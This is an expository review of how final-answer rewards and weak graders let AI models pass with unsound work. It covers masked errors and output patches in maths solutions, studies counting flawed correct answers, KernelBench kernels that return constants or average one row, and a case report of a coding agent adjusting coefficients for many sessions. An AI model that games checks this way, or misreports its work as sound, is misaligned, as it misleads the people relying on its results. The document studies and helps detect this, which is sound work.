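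The share of sound working can fall even when s is greater than u and sound working has a positive average advantage. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sound, 70% are patched, 10% are wrong, and every patch passes. Then s is 1 and u is 7/8, so the assumption holds. Sound and patched answers each get an advantage of +0.33, but the model produces patched answers three and a half times as often, so training reinforces them three and a half times as often. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the route that starts out most common among those the grader accepts eventually takes over entirely, and here that route would be patching.

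Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this more generally. They call an answer a hack if the grader accepts it although it fails the intended task, so masked errors count as hacks if the task includes sound working. Expected reward depends only on the total share of accepted answers, so it can rise while the share of hacks among them also rises. They identify two influences on the share of hacks. The first always pushes it up, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are. The second can push it up or down, depending on whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell.

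They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the rewards and updates would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. The proof assumes that the grader's verdicts are the only information available about correctness. A mathematician who read the solutions would have other information.

Training can also stop correcting the working before it is sound. After 400 steps of the training run that Wen and colleagues repeated, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time. For the typical question of this kind, only about 70% of the correct answers had correct reasoning. When all the answers in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, so a final-answer reward cannot correct the flawed reasoning behind the other 30%.

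Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar figure in *FAPO*, using a different model and judge. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with final-answer rewards, and about 30% of its correct answers contained an invalid reasoning step throughout training, even as accuracy rose. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, saw the share of correct answers with sound reasoning improve. But even with a constant 30% flawed, both sound and flawed correct answers become more common as accuracy rises. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, for example, sound correct answers would go from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and flawed ones from 6% to 18%.

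Ding and colleagues think flawed solutions are useful at first. They found that flawed reasoning was most common among correct answers to problems the model rarely solved. They describe these answers as stepping stones to proper solutions, but think the flawed answers later become an obstacle because they keep earning full reward. That fits the comparison of patches and repairs, since a repair is least likely to succeed when the model is weak. But neither they nor Wen and colleagues counted output patches separately from guesses, skipped steps and other flaws, so we can infer little about patches in particular from the 30%.

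### Varied training problems

A model trains on many questions, and a patch that works on some will fail on others. The absolute-value patch fails whenever the curves cross. If repairs succeed 59% of the time, as assumed above, the patch earns more reward on average than attempting a repair only if the curves cross in fewer than 41% of the training problems. Wen and colleagues likewise see preparing a comprehensive and diverse set of questions as the main job left for people when s is near 1 and u near 0.

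This constrains patches, and is probably the main reason to expect crude ones, such as tuned constants, to disappear. But a failed patch is penalised only if another answer in the same group succeeds. If the curves cross and every attempt at a proper derivation also fails, all eight answers score 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. To discourage the patch, training therefore needs problems where the patch fails but the model can sometimes find a proper solution.

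A weak model can still settle on the wrong method. Barzilai and colleagues prove this with a small example. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The grader always accepts 11 but accepts 22 only when the prompt is 1, so 22 is right half the time.

Let q be the model's initial chance of writing a 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it passes with probability q, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it passes with probability (1 − q)/2. The second probability is higher when q is below 1/3, and training then leads the model to write 22 every time and stay at 50% accuracy. When q is above 1/3, the model learns to write 11 and reaches 100%.

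The proof uses a simpler update than GRPO, one that learns only from accepted answers. With GRPO's advantages and large groups, the threshold falls to 1/4, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the rare successes on the prompt 2. The trap is smaller but remains, even though half of the prompts expose the wrong method.

Adding more varied problems also does not discourage a shortcut that the grader accepts on every problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies puzzles in which a model must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the label of each train instead, and a grader that checked only the labels accepted this. The tested models without such training did not use the shortcut. The listings failed when the researchers also checked each answer on a version of the puzzle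 with the same logical structure, where a genuine rule still holds.

An answer format can also hide errors, and training on more problems in that format would not remove them. The problems used to train DAPO-Qwen-32B all had whole-number answers. If a question asks for m + n, where the solution is the fraction m/n, a model that finds n/m instead still earns the reward because the sum is the same. This would remain true however many such questions the training set contained.

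## Studies that read the working behind correct answers

A program can count correct answers, but someone has to read the solutions to see how many rest on sound working. Since 2025, several teams have recruited mathematicians and scientists to do this. They estimate that anywhere from about 1% to about half of correct answers have unsound working. The studies differ in the models and problems they used and in what they counted as a flaw.

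### Competition mathematics

Guo and colleagues applied their strict standard, under which every step must follow, to MathOlympiadEval, their own set of competition problems. Two models trained with final-answer rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Graduate students with maths competition experience marked the reasoning with the official solutions available, and different experts reviewed the marks in three rounds. The results below are for the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof.

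| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning (problems from an online forum) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Although 80.1% of the answers were correct, only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. Guo and colleagues write in their introduction that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions were flawed, but in their results 57.7% is the share of correct OpenMathReasoning answers that had *sound* reasoning.

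The zero for the IMO is less surprising given that IMO problems often ask for all the numbers or functions with some property. A few trials may suggest the answer, but the hard part is proving that nothing else works. Mang and colleagues reproduce a model's solution to one such problem, which asks for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation. The model tried three simple pairs, found that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 works when n = 1, and declared this pair the only solution, which is correct. Along the way, it misread f²(n), which here means f(f(n)), as n². As written, the resulting equation rules out the model's answer, but the model kept that answer.

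Logical fallacies were the main error in 59.8% of the flawed solutions in MathOlympiadEval, and guessing was the main error in 34.1%. Circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and calculation errors together made up the remaining 6% or so. A sign error hidden by an absolute value would normally count as a calculation error, so such masking probably explains little of the gap between 80.1% and 39.7%.

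Other readers found fewer flaws. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had taken part in the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. For one part of the corpus, they took 112 problems from a benchmark that normally checks only final answers, and kept only solutions with the right answer. When a valid proof was required as well, accuracy fell from the final-answer level by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. To prevent overly strict grading, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote guidelines for the judges on which omissions to accept.

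Human readers make mistakes too. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. These errors matter most when flaws are rare. If judges wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs and wrongly accept 5% of invalid ones, a true flaw rate of 3.3% would be measured as 8%, while a true rate of 28% would be measured as about 30%.

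### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues studied how wrong reasoning reaches right answers. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems, 680 in all, from Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained with final-answer rewards. The problems came from four benchmarks, including the AIME and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of categories, and four doctoral students with training in advanced mathematics then checked each solution and could propose further categories. They judged the working unsound in 152 of the 403 solutions with correct answers, or 38%, but the published counts by category add up to 131.

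| Category | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct value after a series of confused steps |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area |
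| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

Errors in several of these categories need not produce a wrong value that a later step could hide. A solver who divides by x without checking that x is not 0 can get the right number on every line, and the only fault is the missing justification.

Outcome irrelevance is the category closest to masking by a final operation. If the question in the example had asked for x + 1 rather than |x|, the same working would have given −4 instead of 6. Mang and colleagues' instructions for an AI judge list other ways this happens. A model may round too early when the answer is needed only to one decimal place, or lose the imaginary part of a number when the question asks for the real part. The category also includes pairs of errors that cancel, so the 15 cases mix errors masked by the question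 with errors that cancelled by luck. No separate category covers an absolute value or a clip that the model added itself, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common output patches are.

One solution that Mang and colleagues analyse in detail shows how a question can hide a much larger mistake than a sign error. A process moves a point in three steps: reflect it in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, and reflect it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model treated each step as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1).

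The process sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and a second round sends the point back to (x, y). Undoing two rounds therefore has the same effect as undoing six. If the question had involved five rounds, the model's method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

The sum m + n can hide a wrong probability in a similar way. In another example from Mang and colleagues, the required answer is m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms. The correct probability is 7/22, or about 0.32, but invalid reasoning leads to 9/20, or 0.45. The wrong solution still earns full marks because 7 + 22 and 9 + 20 both equal 29.

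Fourteen fractions between 0 and 1 in lowest terms, from 1/28 to 14/15, have a numerator and denominator that add up to 29. Suppose a wrong method is equally likely to produce any such lowest-terms fraction with a denominator of at most 30, other than the correct answer, 7/22. Of these 276 fractions, 13 give 29, so the error stays hidden about 5% of the time. This chance depends on the sum, since only four fractions give 30. Asking for the probability itself would expose all of these errors.

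Mang and colleagues classify this example as numerical coincidence, although it fits outcome irrelevance about as well. The model was lucky to get 9/20, but that luck helped only because the question converts many different fractions to the same whole number.

### Answers the model may have remembered

Miracle steps are harder to explain. In one case, the model set up a wrong equation,

a + b + c + d − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 3600,

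and correctly solved it to get x = −827. On the next line it wrote x = 73, the right answer, with no explanation. For the equation to give 73, the right-hand side would have to be 900 instead of 3600, but the model did not go back and change it. It replaced a wrong value with the right one and left the cause of the error in place, much as an output patch does.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working. They used beam search, which tracks many likely outputs at once, to collect the model's 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

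A model that can produce an answer without deriving it can jump to that answer when a derivation fails. Mang and colleagues think the model they studied probably memorised some answers from its pre-training data, and they give reasons to doubt three other explanations. The model solves fewer than 20% of the hardest problems at the first attempt, which suggests that the problems are not just easy for it. Blind guessing would do much worse than the model did, since 64 different guesses among the AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The right answer also turned up about as often on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas or functions, so the model is unlikely to be relying on rough estimates to narrow the range.

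These arguments make memorisation plausible without proving it. The model's guesses were specific to each problem, but they could have come from either memory or partial reasoning that the model never wrote down. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than memory. The difference between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence, because with only 21 miracle steps it amounts to about four cases. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation rather than a cause. A better test would change the numbers in each problem, or use problems written after the model's training data was collected, so that the model could still estimate the answers but not recall them.

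### Leading models

Mang and colleagues also tested the leading models of 2025 on 32 deliberately tricky questions. Qwen3-4B had found the right answer to each question at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound working. Each leading model answered every question once, and human annotators read the solutions.

| Model (September 2025) | Correct answers | Unsound working | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
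| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

Every question selected was known to have at least one flawed route to the right answer, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the same models were right for the wrong reasons on ordinary problems. The ranking of the models may be more informative, but there were so few solutions that the gaps between adjacent models could be due to chance. The annotators also noted that o4-mini often wrote very brief solutions, which may have raised its rate by leaving out steps they needed to see.

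Measurements on 2026 models use harder questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Many came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limit of what models could do when it appeared. They looked for solution hacking, their term for getting the right answer by search, guessing or recall at the step the problem was meant to test. They found it in 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5 and 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison, had the highest rate, at 44.1%.

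Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 of these solutions, and a panel of three AI models judged the rest. The panel agreed with the specialists on about 75% of the 300. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the specialists found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the solutions they passed. But with those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut. The sample also contained an unusually large share of suspicious solutions, which probably inflated the false alarms. The figure of 8.2% for Gemini could therefore be either too high or too low.

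Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied fewer solutions in more detail. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions, two AI models debated the errors in all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had made which claim. Of the 154 correct answers, 24 had a false statement in the working. Only two of these 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer.

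In both of those cases, the question allowed very few possible answers. Part of one question was whether a certain frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, which is the wrong reason, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too. The other question was how many values in a list are below 14. The model wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal, but its count was still correct because both are below 14.

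In seven further solutions, a numerical or algebraic error had no effect on the requested result. In one, the answer was a product of two sums, and the model put the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, into each. The two factors always multiply to 1, so the error canceled out. This is the same kind of masking as in the |x| example, and it came from the problem's structure, not from anything the model added.

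### Why harder problems have higher rates

Most of these studies found more false positives on harder problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this in an earlier generation of open models. Mang and colleagues published human labels for the pooled answers of two versions of their model. Among correct answers, 14% had unsound working on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, and 53% did on OlympiadBench.

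False positives can make up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems because sound solutions are rarer, even if models reason no more carelessly. Suppose flawed working leads to the right answer in 5% of attempts, whatever the difficulty. If sound working succeeds in 80% of attempts at an easy problem, false positives make up 5/85 of the correct answers, or 6%. If it succeeds in only 10% of attempts at a hard problem, they make up 5/15, or 33%.

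Ren and colleagues also found the fewest shortcuts in PHYBench, a set of difficult physics problems, and the most in the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that this is because whole-number answers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

### How strict should "sound" be?

These studies differ a good deal in what they count against a correct answer.

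| Study | What counts against a correct answer | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any step that does not follow | 50% |
| Mang and colleagues | Any of the six kinds of flaw | 38% |
| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut at the step the problem tests | 8% to 44% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | An invalid proof, with some omissions allowed | 8% to almost 30% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement | 16% |
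| Yeadon and colleagues | No valid argument for the answer | 1% |

The last two rows are the most instructive because they describe the same solutions. The strict count includes eight errors that the model made while exploring an idea or corrected before its conclusion, and seven on points the question did not ask about. Excluding these but keeping the seven hidden calculation errors gives a count of nine solutions out of 154, or 6%. Even the strict count is lenient in one way: Yeadon and colleagues did not penalise a plausible claim just because the model left out its justification, whereas Guo and colleagues would.

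A single question can produce flaws of very different weight. One item in the 32-question set asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

Claude Sonnet 4 found one pair by trial, reported that some other attempts had failed, and answered 1. GPT-5 also answered 1, but overlooked a possible zero denominator while simplifying. Both count as false positives, but Claude never showed that no second pair exists, which is the whole difficulty of the question. GPT-5's omission may take only one extra line to fix.

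(A short proof is available. For positive numbers, p + q is at least 2√(pq), with equality only when p = q. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.)

Ren and colleagues' standard can also reject working that proves its answer. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of consecutive primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The method is sound for finding the primes, but it doesn't demonstrate the particular technique an examiner might want to see.

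For a problem that asks only for an answer, it seems reasonable to require working that establishes the answer by any method, and to forgive side remarks and corrected slips. Errors hidden by the last operation need more care. Wang and colleagues let their annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. Hidden errors never affect it, so a reader following this rule could pass the solution that finds x = −5. Such an error should count if the aim is a method that also works on other problems.

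The answer check can also be too lenient. Ren and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference value, so 0.18 would match a reference of 0.175. Yeadon and colleagues warn that 0.18 does not necessarily agree with 0.175, because the match may come from rounding alone. A solution with a small numerical error could therefore be a false positive in Ren and colleagues' study and a wrong answer in Yeadon and colleagues'.

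### Causes and intentions

Reading finished solutions can establish how common false positives are, but not what caused them. Guo and colleagues attribute the flaws in their sample to reward hacking, and both of their models had been trained with final-answer rewards. But their annotators did not read solutions that the same models wrote before that training. The flaws may already have been there, and may even have been more frequent. Wen and colleagues found such flaws more often in an original model than in its trained version.

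Ren and colleagues likewise suggest that final-answer rewards encourage guessing, but they present this as a conjecture that needs a controlled training experiment. In their comparison of successive models, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 50% to 20% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35% in Opus 4.8. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward because each version differs from the last in many ways.

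The model's intentions are even harder to judge. When it went from x = −827 to x = 73, it may have remembered the answer, or it may have noticed the mistake in its equation and corrected it without saying so. The written solution would be the same either way.

Sometimes a model reveals where its answer came from. Ren and colleagues describe one that got stuck while deriving the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It wrote that the curve is a parabola, added "I've seen this", and then gave a two-line justification. This is good evidence that the model recalled the answer and wrote the argument afterwards, but much weaker evidence that it was trying to get past a grader, since a student who remembered the result might write the same thing.

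## Code benchmarks in which a final operation hides wrong programs

Few of the false positives in mathematics came from a final operation, and those that did usually depended on a particular wrong value. KernelBench, a programming benchmark released in 2025, includes tasks whose last steps hide almost any earlier mistake.

KernelBench tests whether models can speed up the calculations inside neural networks. Each task gives the model a short reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used Python library, and the model must write a faster equivalent, called a kernel, for a graphics processor (GPU). The main collection has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, sequences of operations, and whole networks. The grader runs the kernel and the reference program on the same random inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance, normally 0.01. It also measures the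 speedup, the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's.

### Tasks that always give the same output

Task 80 at Level 2 multiplies the input by a weight matrix, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean, and applies GELU, a common neural network function. Taking the maximum leaves one number in each row, and the mean of one number is the number itself, so the subtraction always gives 0. GELU maps 0 to 0, so the final output is always 0.

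For example, if a row of the matrix product is 2.1, −0.4 and 5.3, the maximum is 5.3, the mean of that single value is 5.3, and the difference is 0. A kernel with a mistake in its matrix multiplication might find a maximum of 4.8, but 4.8 − 4.8 is also 0, so the last operations destroy all the information in the product.

*KernelClaw* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that write and improve kernels. For Task 80, the system produced a kernel that ignores its input values and fills the output with zeros. The kernel passed the official test, and additional random tests would not reject it because the reference program also returns zeros for ordinary finite inputs. Sun and colleagues discarded it anyway because it skips the computation the task was meant to measure.

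They did accept some kernels that use algebra to avoid a large matrix multiplication. One task adds up each row of a matrix product, and adding up the weights first gives the same total with much less work. The shorter calculation also departs from the reference program's steps, but it still uses every input and weight, so a mistake in it would normally change the output. In Task 80, no mistake in the matrix multiplication can change the output.

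*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. After a convolution (which combines neighbouring input values using a small filter), the reference program averages over channels, leaving one number at each position. It then adds a constant and applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. A one-entry list always becomes 1, so the remaining steps produce the same output everywhere. A model-written kernel used the constant 1 directly, with a comment explaining why, and ran about 123 times as fast as the reference.

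That kernel still contains code for the convolution, but nothing uses the result, so the test cannot detect that the code is wrong when the stride is 2. With a filter of width 3 and padding of 1, for instance, the convolution's output at position 1 along an axis should combine inputs 0 and 1, but the loop stops after input 0.

In both examples the masking is built into the task, as in the question that asks for |x|. The models did not add an operation to make a wrong value pass, so these kernels are not output patches. But they would do well under a reward that also counts speed. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that gives 0.1 to a kernel that compiles but fails the test. A kernel that passes gets 0.5 plus up to 0.5 for speed, reaching the maximum when it runs twice as fast as the reference. On Task 80, a full implementation that only matched the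 reference's speed would score 0.75, while the kernel that returns zeros would score 1. Wiedemann and colleagues left this task out of their experiments, along with others that Lange and colleagues had flagged.

### Tasks that barely respond to the test inputs

Some tasks have outputs that can vary but hardly do on the grader's test inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of relu(x − 2). ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the grader draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative, so the correct output is always 0 and a kernel that returns only zeros passes. An input of 5 would expose the kernel, because the correct output is 3. A large test with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution would also expose it, since about 2.3% of that distribution's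 values are above 2.

Zhu and colleagues also list mean(softmax(x)) as insensitive to uniform random inputs. The softmax of n numbers always adds up to 1, so its mean is always 1/n. For example, the softmax of 1, 2 and 3 is about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which has a mean of 1/3. Since no other input distribution would change the mean, the only remedy is to change the task.

The grader's tolerance can hide errors much as rounding does. The softmax outputs for 10,000 numbers average 0.0001, and usually all of them are below 0.01. If the grader allows an absolute error of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros then passes, even though the correct outputs depend on the inputs.

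Sun and colleagues found a second problem in their own results, caused by averaging. Task 100 at Level 1 computes the hinge loss for every entry in a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix, then takes the mean. Their system's kernel used only the first row. It passed because the grader filled the whole matrix from one random distribution, so the mean for one long row was close to the full mean. If the entries are uniform between 0 and 1 and the targets are 1 or −1, the two means typically differ by about 0.0016, well within the tolerance.

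Rerunning this test with a new random seed (the number that determines the random inputs) would not help, because the new first row would also resemble the new matrix. The test would need a matrix whose rows differ from each other, such as one with much larger values in the later rows.

### What the audits measured

The best-known figures about KernelBench's flaws combine masking with other problems.

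METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes the earliest of these audits. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks, although later authors give the number as about 40 or 43. Its filters looked for outputs that were too close to zero, varied too little between random seeds, or were too uniform. The tasks they caught included functions that simplify to a constant, activation functions such as relu(x − 2) on unsuitable inputs, and averages over large arrays. METR did not publish a count for each type, so it is unclear how many of the 45 had a final operation that masks wrong programs.

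Zhu and colleagues sampled three model-written kernels for each Level 1 task, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests that would expose them, and checked the tests by hand. They then ran the tests on a large collection of kernels from an earlier project by Lange and colleagues and found that the original grader had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

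Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the tests. KernelBench changed the numbers in the input arrays but not the arrays' sizes or their layout in memory, so a kernel could pass the tests and still fail on arrays of a different size. The error is hidden because the grader never runs the case that would expose it, not because a later operation removes a wrong value. The 31-point figure comes from one system's output, so it may not apply to other models.

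Lange and colleagues ran their own kernel-writing system on the 200 tasks at Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 after they removed the tasks they considered compromised. To find these tasks, they used four numerical filters and asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to identify reference programs that were inefficient or did redundant work. Their published lists contain 88 tasks.

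| Reason for removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Inefficient reference program and no other flaw | 62 |
| Output barely responds to the input, with or without other flaws | 22 |
| Output responds to the input but is too uniform along some axis | 4 |

Most of the removed tasks therefore did not involve hidden errors. In one of them, the reference program multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, as if it were an ordinary matrix. A model's kernel scaled each row instead and ran 51 times as fast. The kernel is correct, and the speedup comes from the reference program's inefficiency.

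Some of the 22 insensitive tasks differ from Task 80. They include ordinary softmax, whose outputs are merely small, and several loss functions that average over many values. But a few tasks can have a large effect on an average. If 3.13 is the arithmetic mean over 200 tasks, the kernel with the hard-coded softmax contributed about 0.6 of the 3.13.

Sun and colleagues show this more directly, because they replaced only two kernels. They read every kernel with a speedup above 10 and replaced the ones for Task 80 and the hinge loss with the fastest valid kernels their system had found for those tasks. The average speedup fell from 6.98 to 3.47 at Level 1 and from 7.89 to 3.92 at Level 2. Each level has 100 tasks, so each replaced kernel must have had a speedup at least 350 higher than its replacement. METR reports a geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to such outliers. Raising one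 of 100 speedups from 1 to 400 would increase the geometric mean by only about 6%.

### Repairing the tasks

A benchmark designer can find many insensitive tasks without looking at any model's kernel. The filters used by Lange and colleagues, which they based on METR's, run the reference program repeatedly with new random numbers. They reject a task in any of these cases:

- All outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01.
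- The outputs have a standard deviation below 0.01 when both the weights and the inputs change.
- The outputs vary by less than 0.01 when only the inputs change.
- The outputs are too uniform along one of the array's axes.

Changing only the inputs matters because a function may depend on the network's weights but not on its input. Three Level 2 tasks on the lists appear to be like this, since their outputs varied enough when everything changed but not when only the inputs did.

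Wiedemann and colleagues think two of the criteria used by Lange and colleagues remove too many tasks. They saw no problems with kernels for tasks that failed the uniformity test, and point out that an output with only two values along an axis can easily have a low standard deviation. They also think an inefficient reference is no reason to drop a task, because every model is compared with the same reference. The language model that identified inefficient references was also sometimes wrong. Without these two criteria, 223 of the 250 tasks would remain.

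Their objection to the inefficiency criterion is convincing for a study of hidden errors, because an inefficient reference inflates the speedup but doesn't make a wrong kernel pass. The uniformity filter is harder to judge, because the absence of bad kernels in one set of experiments doesn't show that a task would catch them.

KernelBench's developers preferred to repair tasks where they could. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision that reordered operations that had cancelled each other out, such as a softmax after a global mean. The developers kept some unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged, if these reflected real use or tested a difficult case. They intended every revised task's outputs to vary with the input.

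The revision missed Task 80, which Lange and colleagues had flagged in the original version under all four numerical filters. Sun and colleagues found that it still returned zeros in v0.1. The revision may also have introduced the problem with the hinge loss, since that task was not on the lists that Lange and colleagues made from the original version. The developers enlarged many arrays so that running times would be long enough to measure accurately, but the mean of a larger random array varies less. A designer who changes the size of a task therefore needs to run the sensitivity filters again.

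### Improving the tests

Better inputs help when right and wrong kernels can produce different outputs on the task. METR varied the weights in some tasks and the spread of the inputs in others, which exposes a kernel that returns a stored answer. KernelBench v0.1 added an option to draw inputs from several distributions, including some that produce only positive numbers or occasional very large ones. But it kept the standard normal distribution as the default, so researchers have to opt in to the harder test.

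Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels with several input sizes and starting weights and includes tasks that calculate the derivatives needed to train networks. These tests address the failures that Zhu and colleagues found, but they would not expose wrong kernels on a task like Task 80. Its output is zero for every input size and set of weights, so its derivatives are also zero.

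A stricter tolerance exposes other errors. *The FM Agent* (2025) lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001, which would usually catch the kernel that averages only one row, but correct kernels may also fail. *The FM Agent* justifies the new value by the precision of 16-bit numbers. However, adjacent numbers in the standard 16-bit format are about 0.001 apart just above 1, so rounding alone could exceed the new tolerance.

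Wiedemann and colleagues instead divide each error by the size of the correct output and require the result to be below 0.01 for 99% of the values. This stops a kernel from passing just because the correct outputs are small. They applied their stricter tests to kernels from the earlier project that Zhu and colleagues had audited, using the fastest published kernel for each of 229 tasks. Of these kernels, 53 failed.

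However, allowing 1% of values to be wrong creates a different gap. With standard normal inputs, relu(x − 3) is positive only about 0.13% of the time. A kernel that always returns zero would therefore pass the 99% rule, but the original test would reject it if any input were above 3.01. The relative test also does not help when the correct output is always zero.

A kernel's running time can reveal skipped work that its output hides. KernelBench's developers recommend calculating the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required work. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A faster kernel must have skipped some of the work. That might be a shortcut like the one in Task 80 or a legitimate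 simplification like adding up the weights first, so someone still has to read the code. This check would not catch a kernel that does all the work but makes a mistake.

Researchers were using these checks unevenly in 2026. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a revised benchmark, responds to earlier criticism of correctness testing. According to Turing, a company with its own kernel benchmark, the revised version tests kernels on input distributions that the model has not seen and compares them with a faster version of the reference. The best model's geometric-mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than the new baseline on average. Because the inputs and the baseline both changed, the drop cannot be used to estimate how many kernels had hidden errors.

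Sun and colleagues, also in 2026, still used the default tolerance of 0.01 and relied on reading the fastest kernels afterwards, which caught two that had skipped most of the computation. They did not read kernels with speedups of 10 or less, where a masked error in an otherwise complete calculation would be more likely to appear.

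## Case reports of AI agents adjusting outputs instead of fixing errors

The masking in KernelBench came from its tasks and tests. The best evidence of output patches comes from published accounts by people who used an AI agent in their own work and closely examined what it had done.

### A tuned constant in cosmology software

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the fullest case report. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote software called CLAX-PT. The software predicts how galaxies cluster and returns nine power spectra, curves that show how strong the clustering is at each scale. An established program, CLASS-PT, does the same calculation, so the agent could run oracle tests, which required the two programs' results to agree to within about 1%.

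Nguyen's written instructions included a rule against fudge factors. If a test failed by even 0.2%, there was a bug to find, and Nguyen would reject any multiplier tuned to make the test pass.

Three of the spectra describe where matter and galaxies are, and these passed within the first 24 sessions. The other six describe the positions astronomers infer from redshift, which a galaxy's own motion distorts. The errors in these six ranged from 8% to 86%. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, added terms and changed integration rules, and each fix improved one spectrum while making another worse.

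No choice of coefficients could have worked. Sound waves in the early universe left ripples in the spectra, and large-scale motions of matter blur those ripples. The agent's code assumed equal blurring in all directions. In redshift measurements, the blurring depends on μ, the cosine of the angle between the direction of measurement and the line of sight:

Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO².

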